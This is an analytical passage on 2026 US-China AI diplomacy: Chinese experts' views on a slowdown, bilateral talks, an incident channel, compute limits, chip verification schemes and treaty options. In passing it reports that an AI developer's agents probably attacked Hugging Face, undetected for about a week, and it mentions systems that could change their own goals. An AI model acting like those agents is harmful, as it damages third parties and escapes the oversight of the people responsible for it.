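The state-run newspaper Global Times was blunter. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that Chinese experts think both American camps want to contain China. In their view, officials who reject a moratorium want to preserve American dominance, and executives who ask for a slowdown want to stop their competitors from catching up. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down".

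The charge is partly fair, because Amodei wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to protect the American lead. A Chinese reader could reasonably see this as a plan in which China slows down first. Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did within three months.

These experts don't speak for the government. Ma is an industry commentator, and the others Qi quotes work on international trade. People closer to Chinese AI policy spoke at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development mattered above everything else. He wanted regulators to restrict systems that could exceed their design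 limits or change their own goals, but otherwise leave AI development alone.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to letting powerful people with interests at stake decide the speed of progress. He would treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. In the US, however, employees of AI companies are asking for a slower pace as well as executives. The employees wrote an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei links to when he introduces his plan. Their support weakens Gong's objection a little, but many employees own shares in their companies.

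Xue Lan, dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, moderated the forum. He said AI systems had already begun to improve their successors, so he shares the premise behind Amodei's main worry. He favored continuous attention to how models behave over slower development.

The two sides' positions are closer than the headlines suggest. Supporters of a slowdown fear something close to a system that can change its own goals, and a strict rule against building one could delay frontier research. Gao and Amodei might disagree about how many systems such a rule should cover.

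Xi has said more about risk than Trump. In the summer he called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In his Shanghai speech, he also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which sounds like a complaint about American export controls. Concern about control makes a Chinese slowdown more plausible, but Xi has not proposed a pause or a limit on training, and a government with that concern can still want more AI.

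### What did the two governments agree in 2026?

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration held its own first round in September 2026. The Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of trade talks and calls it candid and constructive. Trade negotiators can offer concessions on chips and tariffs, but they lack the expertise to inspect a training run.

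Xi arrived in Washington two days later. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that the talks had gone ahead while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi used the White House meeting to urge safeguards, so Trump's account of China's position was at best incomplete.

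At the summit, the two governments committed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence". Neither statement mentions limits on development. A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

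The incident channel needs a lot of work before anyone can use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to assign technical staff and agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

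Washington and Beijing can't use an alert channel to warn each other about incidents their companies haven't noticed. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Washington could have told Beijing nothing useful during that week except that it didn't know who was responsible. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

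Bessent had described a wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

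Bessent then said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. The agreement would go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which military decisions the agreement would cover.

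The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December, so it is unclear whether the round took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The 2026 talks therefore covered accidents, testing and military use. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. The November announcements went slightly further than the September ones, but nobody has put them in writing.

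### What would a mutual slowdown have to limit?

An agreement to slow down would need a limit that both sides could measure. They care about capability, but nobody can measure a model's capability before training it, so most proposals start with limits on compute.

Suppose the two countries agreed that no training run could use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report runs above that size, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The run would then take

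10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips and roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, enough for some 30,000 American homes. With 1,000 smuggled chips, the same run would take almost eight years. A limit meant to freeze the frontier of late 2026 would be higher than this, so a run that broke it would be even bigger.

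A fixed limit gets weaker as researchers find better methods. If the compute needed keeps halving every 2 to 2.9 months, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimates imply, a developer could match the original run's result a year later with 450 to 1,650 chips. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because some of it comes from copying stronger models. Still, a pause of several years would have to lower the limit over time or also restrict research into better methods.

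An agreement that covered only the main training run would let both sides keep using compute to improve their existing models through reinforcement learning and to have finished models do AI research. Lifland and colleagues' proposal to cap the share of compute that goes into research would cover more of this activity, but inspectors would have to know what each chip was doing.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

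A verification system would first establish where the chips are. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or their memory, which makes those chips easier to track. Manufacturers could report each chip's serial number and buyer, and inspectors could visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. But 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will make up only about two-thirds of Chinese computing power at the end of 2027. Counting the rest would require records from Chinese factories or visits to them, and sales by smugglers would go unreported.

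Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are computing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper named after a language model:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model at different stages.
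3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and compare their fingerprints with the developer's record.
4. They rerun small parts of the training to make sure that the record is genuine.

Inspectors can use the fingerprints to detect a mismatch without seeing the model. They also don't need to check every chip. If a hidden run takes up a share *f* of the computing time and inspectors check *n* random moments, they miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a run that uses 1% of the time, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it. This works only if inspectors know about the chips and nobody has tampered with the fingerprints.

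Protecting secrets is the harder part. A data centre may hold trade secrets, customers' messages and military work. One proposal is to do the rerunning on a small group of computers inside the developer's own building, and let only a "yes" or "no" leave the room. Both governments would have to trust those computers, and there is little of that trust now. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip, but Nvidia denied building any. Given that suspicion, the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an American monitoring device without taking it apart first.

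People could do some of the checking instead of machines. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. They would examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished models. An American evaluator inside Alibaba is hard to imagine in 2026. Each country could instead place its own evaluators in its own labs and share their findings, but each would then have to trust the other's evaluators. Whistle-blowers would help more in the United States than in China, where speaking out is more dangerous.

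### What would be hardest to see?

Large sites and large runs are the easiest things to check, and the ideas that make models better are the hardest.

| Activity | What the other side could observe | How a breach could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large data centre | Construction, power supply and cooling, on satellite images | The images don't show what the chips compute |
| First-stage training of a very large model | Thousands of chips exchanging data for months | Inspectors can't enter the site, or don't know about it |
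| Reinforcement learning | Heavy use of chips | Practice attempts look much like answers to customers |
| AI systems doing AI research | Heavy use of an existing model | It looks like ordinary commercial work |
| Inventing better methods | Very little | Small experiments need few chips |

This is awkward for an agreement aimed at recursive self-improvement, which would mostly fall under the last three rows of the table. A pause that both sides could check would cover the part of AI development that worries Amodei least.

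Checks don't have to be perfect, though, if a cheater would gain little before being caught. Suppose China hid a tenth of its compute and used it for forbidden research. Parrack's figures suggest that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so this research would run at about 32% of China's former speed and gain nearly four months of progress in a year. With a seven-month lead, the United States would still be ahead after that year, even if it never noticed the cheating.

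China would need much stricter checks on the United States than the United States would need on China. Parrack puts American compute at about nine times China's, so if the United States hid a tenth of its compute, the hidden part would be nearly as large as China's entire supply. American companies publish their spending and American journalists write about their data centres, which would help China, but Chinese leaders might not want to rely on public reporting for their security.

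### Has verification become possible since 2023?

When Jason Matheny told the Senate in April 2023 that a verifiable international pause was "close to impossible", researchers had only begun to work out how one might work in practice. They have since produced much more detailed plans. In their 2025 review, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (several of them at Matheny's own institute, RAND) describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistle-blower programmes.

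The review concludes that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI development, with enough overlap between methods that the checks would still work if one failed. But most of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it. Satellite images, company reports, interviews and visits need no new inventions, but a monitoring device that two hostile governments both trust would still have to be invented.

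Matheny's judgement therefore still holds for a complete pause that would need immediate verification. It is too pessimistic for a temporary limit on the largest training runs, where a cheater would need tens of thousands of chips in one place. The main obstacle to that limit is getting permission to enter the buildings, which neither government has publicly offered. Research could remove some of the technical obstacles while diplomats negotiate, and it would cost little compared with a frontier model.

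### Treaty, conditional pause or parallel rules?

A *treaty* would give the strongest commitment. It could define the limits, set up an inspectorate and bring in other countries, such as the Netherlands, which supplies chipmaking machines, South Korea, which supplies memory, and Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent servers. But the US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority, and negotiations over inspections can take years, as they did for nuclear tests. AI capabilities change every few months, so the limits in the first draft could be obsolete by ratification.

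A *conditional pause* could start sooner. Both countries would stop on the same day, and each would announce in advance what would make it start again. Possible triggers include a forbidden training run, a refused inspection or a fixed end date. The risk depends on how quickly a country could detect a breach and restart. If China resumed training at full speed, and the United States took three months to notice and another month to restart, a seven-month US lead would shrink to three. If China could manage only the hidden research at 32% speed, the same delay would shrink the lead by little more than a month.

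Triggers can also go off by mistake. If an honest country had a 2% chance of failing each monthly inspection through error, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about one in five. The agreement would need a short period for explanations before anyone resumed, and a cheater would use that period to keep going. The two governments could exchange these explanations through the incident channel agreed in September, but they would first have to staff it.

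*Parallel national rules* require the least trust. Each country would pass similar laws for its own companies, with no treaty and perhaps no foreign inspectors. This design is closest to what people on both sides already support, and it doesn't require them to agree that AI should slow down. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent wants to compare testing methods, and Gong wants safety standards and incident reports modeled on aviation.

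Parallel rules would have the same weakness as a release delay, because a company could meet every testing requirement and still let its AI systems build their successors at full speed. Each government could also read the other's law but not see how strictly officials enforced it. The rules could still do a lot to reduce bad products and careless deployment, and they could later slow AI development if both countries added limits on internal training.

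That order seems more realistic than starting with a treaty. Laws that make companies report incidents and large training runs are useful to each country alone, and any later agreement would need the same reports. The United States is behind here because its federal commitments on frontier safety are voluntary and Trump has promised not to let regulation "stifle" the technology.

### An agreement with China as co-author

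If the United States and China agreed on limits, they would be setting a standard without needing a vote at ISO. They would have to decide how to count operations in a training run, what makes an incident serious and which systems need a human in command. Together they have 89% of the world's computing capacity, by RAND's 2025 figures, so chipmakers would build whatever monitoring features the agreement required, and smaller countries would have good reason to copy its definitions.

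China would then have written half the rules without taking the lead in AI. Supporters of an agreement can see that as a gain, because a government is more likely to obey a rule it helped to write. China voted against the American resolution on anti-satellite tests, for example. A weaker rule that binds China may make the United States safer if China would not be bound by a stronger one.

Opponents can see the same thing as a concession. It would treat China as an equal in a technology where China is behind, and the text might include Beijing's views on state control of information. China would probably also want something in return, most obviously relief from chip controls, given Xi's complaint about national security. Granting that would speed up the Chinese research that an agreement was supposed to slow. Export controls also create a problem for Amodei's plan. They protect the American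 lead during a unilateral slowdown, but they make Chinese experts suspect that a mutual one is a trick.

The size of the concession depends on what the shared rules cover. A definition of a large training run and a requirement that humans approve military strikes both have little political content. A rule on what chatbots may say about governments would be a victory for Beijing, but a slowdown doesn't require one. American negotiators could leave speech out and limit the agreement to compute, testing and incidents.

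Other countries may object to an agreement between only the United States and China. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said at the Shenzhen summit that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for international frameworks. A two-country agreement would come sooner than a global one, but Canada and the rest of the world would have no part in writing its rules.

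Timing also affects which side would get better terms. While the United States has most of the compute and the better models, it can offer to slow down from a position China would like to reach. If Chinese factories learn to make competitive chips in large numbers, Beijing will have less reason to accept American terms. An American government that takes the warnings about China seriously therefore has a reason to negotiate early, though one that expects its lead to last could wait.
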